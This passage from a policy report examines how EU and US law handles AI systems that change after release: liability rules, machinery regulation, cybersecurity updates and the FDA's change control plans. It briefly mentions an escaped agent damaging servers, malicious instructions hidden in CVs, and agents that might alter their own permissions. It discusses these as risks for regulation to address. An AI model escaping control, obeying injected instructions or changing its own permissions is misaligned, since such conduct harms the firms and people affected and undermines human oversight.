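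After the summer's agent incidents, some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

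Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, which the AI Act leaves to other laws. A better argument for waiting to pass a new liability law is that no court has yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, so nobody knows how much it will help. But the directive will not help a company whose servers an escaped agent damages, or an applicant who loses wages. Both must rely mainly on national law and, without seeing a developer's internal records, may have to prove that it was careless. A new liability law would be most useful for these claims.

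### Machinery that learns

Product-safety laws are meant to prevent such harm, and some already have rules for planned change. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, expressly covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their makers must assess hazards that could arise from the ways they intend this behaviour to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

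The robot lawnmower could therefore learn a better route across the lawn, but not learn to drive into the street. The manufacturer would also have to prevent it from learning to ignore feet, for instance with a separate bumper that cuts the motor on contact and that the learning software cannot switch off. A fixed physical limit has an advantage over testing each new version because it works even if nobody predicted what the software would learn.

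The regulation also requires machines to record certain safety-related decisions made by software and keep the data for a year, and to keep a log of new versions of safety software for five years. These records might help the neighbour by showing when the mower stopped reacting to obstacles. If the mower lacked a legally required means of recording, the court would presume that it was defective. But if the neighbour waited two years to sue, the decision records might no longer exist.

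The Machinery Regulation has a narrower test for substantial modification than the AI Act. Roughly, an unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new guards, protective devices or structural measures. Now that the Digital Omnibus has largely exempted machinery from the AI Act, manufacturers have a single set of procedures. But until the Commission adds matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, machines that learn must meet detailed limits on movement but not the AI Act's broader requirements, such as those on training data.

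### Security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the opposite danger, that a company leaves its software unchanged for too long. It requires makers of digital products to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but companies have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 gives 67 practical examples on topics including support periods and substantial modifications.

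A security update that lowers risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not normally count as a substantial modification under this law. The rule encourages companies to fix their products quickly. It suits ordinary programs better than AI models, because a programmer can often close a security hole in an ordinary program by changing a few lines. Retraining a language model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in CVs may also change how it treats harmless CVs, so the company should test such an update for bias and accuracy as well as security.

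### Medical devices and plans for change

EU guidance on medical software mainly sorts changes by type. Devices certified under older EU rules lose their transitional exemption if they change significantly. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national experts, significant changes can include a changed algorithm, a new diagnostic feature, or software that takes over a decision from the user. Minor bug fixes and security patches generally are not significant. For devices certified under the current rules, the notified body must approve planned changes that could affect safety or performance. This gives patients an outside check but causes the delays mentioned earlier.

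The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device makers agree on changes with it in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In 2020 it authorised software that uses AI to guide people taking heart ultrasound images, and it later highlighted the maker's use of such a plan. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance divides a plan into three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

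| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for heart ultrasound software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the software so that it works with two more ultrasound machines |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 1,000 new scans and release only if at least 95% are clear enough for diagnosis |
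| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Check that support for the new machines does not reduce image quality on the old ones |

Once the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. If a version fails the test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the plan generally cannot give the device a new intended use.

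The American approach addresses two difficulties in the AI Act. Plans can cover updates that engineers make by hand as well as automatic ones, while the Act's clearest exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. The impact assessment must also include the combined effect of all planned changes, so it should catch some of the gradual decline that separate checks miss. Most importantly, a regulator reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the maker of a hiring tool in the EU approves its own plan.

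An FDA plan covers only one device, so it would not prevent the problem in Schnurr's hospital example, where one company's planned update disturbs another company's system.

### What carries over to general-purpose systems?

The heart ultrasound software does one task, and experts can judge whether an image is good enough. Its maker can set a pass mark before knowing what the next version will look like. People might use a general assistant for tasks as different as writing contracts and planning holidays, so no single score can show that a new version is safe for everything they do with it.

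Adding more tests brings its own problem. Suppose a developer checks each new version on 20 independent tasks and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. Even if nothing has become worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can set a stricter threshold for what counts as a decline on each test, but it then needs more data to detect real declines. With thousands of tasks, it would either investigate false alarms constantly or miss many small faults.

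Detailed plans can still work for particular uses of a general model. A company that turns an assistant into a CV filter knows which task matters and can test the filter on that task with every update. A model developer can also set pass marks for a few dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon, although passing would be little evidence of how the model behaves in other areas.

The rules for machinery suggest that a developer can limit what a general agent is able to do without listing all its tasks or predicting everything it will learn. A mower can be limited to a movement space, and a software agent can be limited by permissions. For example, the agent may be allowed to read a calendar but not a mailbox full of CVs, and to draft a payment but not send it. The agent must not be able to change those permissions itself. Such limits help less with a chat assistant that causes harm through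 what it tells people, because its words are the service it provides.

Product liability also works well for self-modifying AI, because it does not depend on a list of approved changes. A court can ask whether the product was unsafe and who still controlled it, even if nobody foresaw how it would behave. But it can award compensation only after someone has been harmed, and only for the kinds of harm the directive covers.
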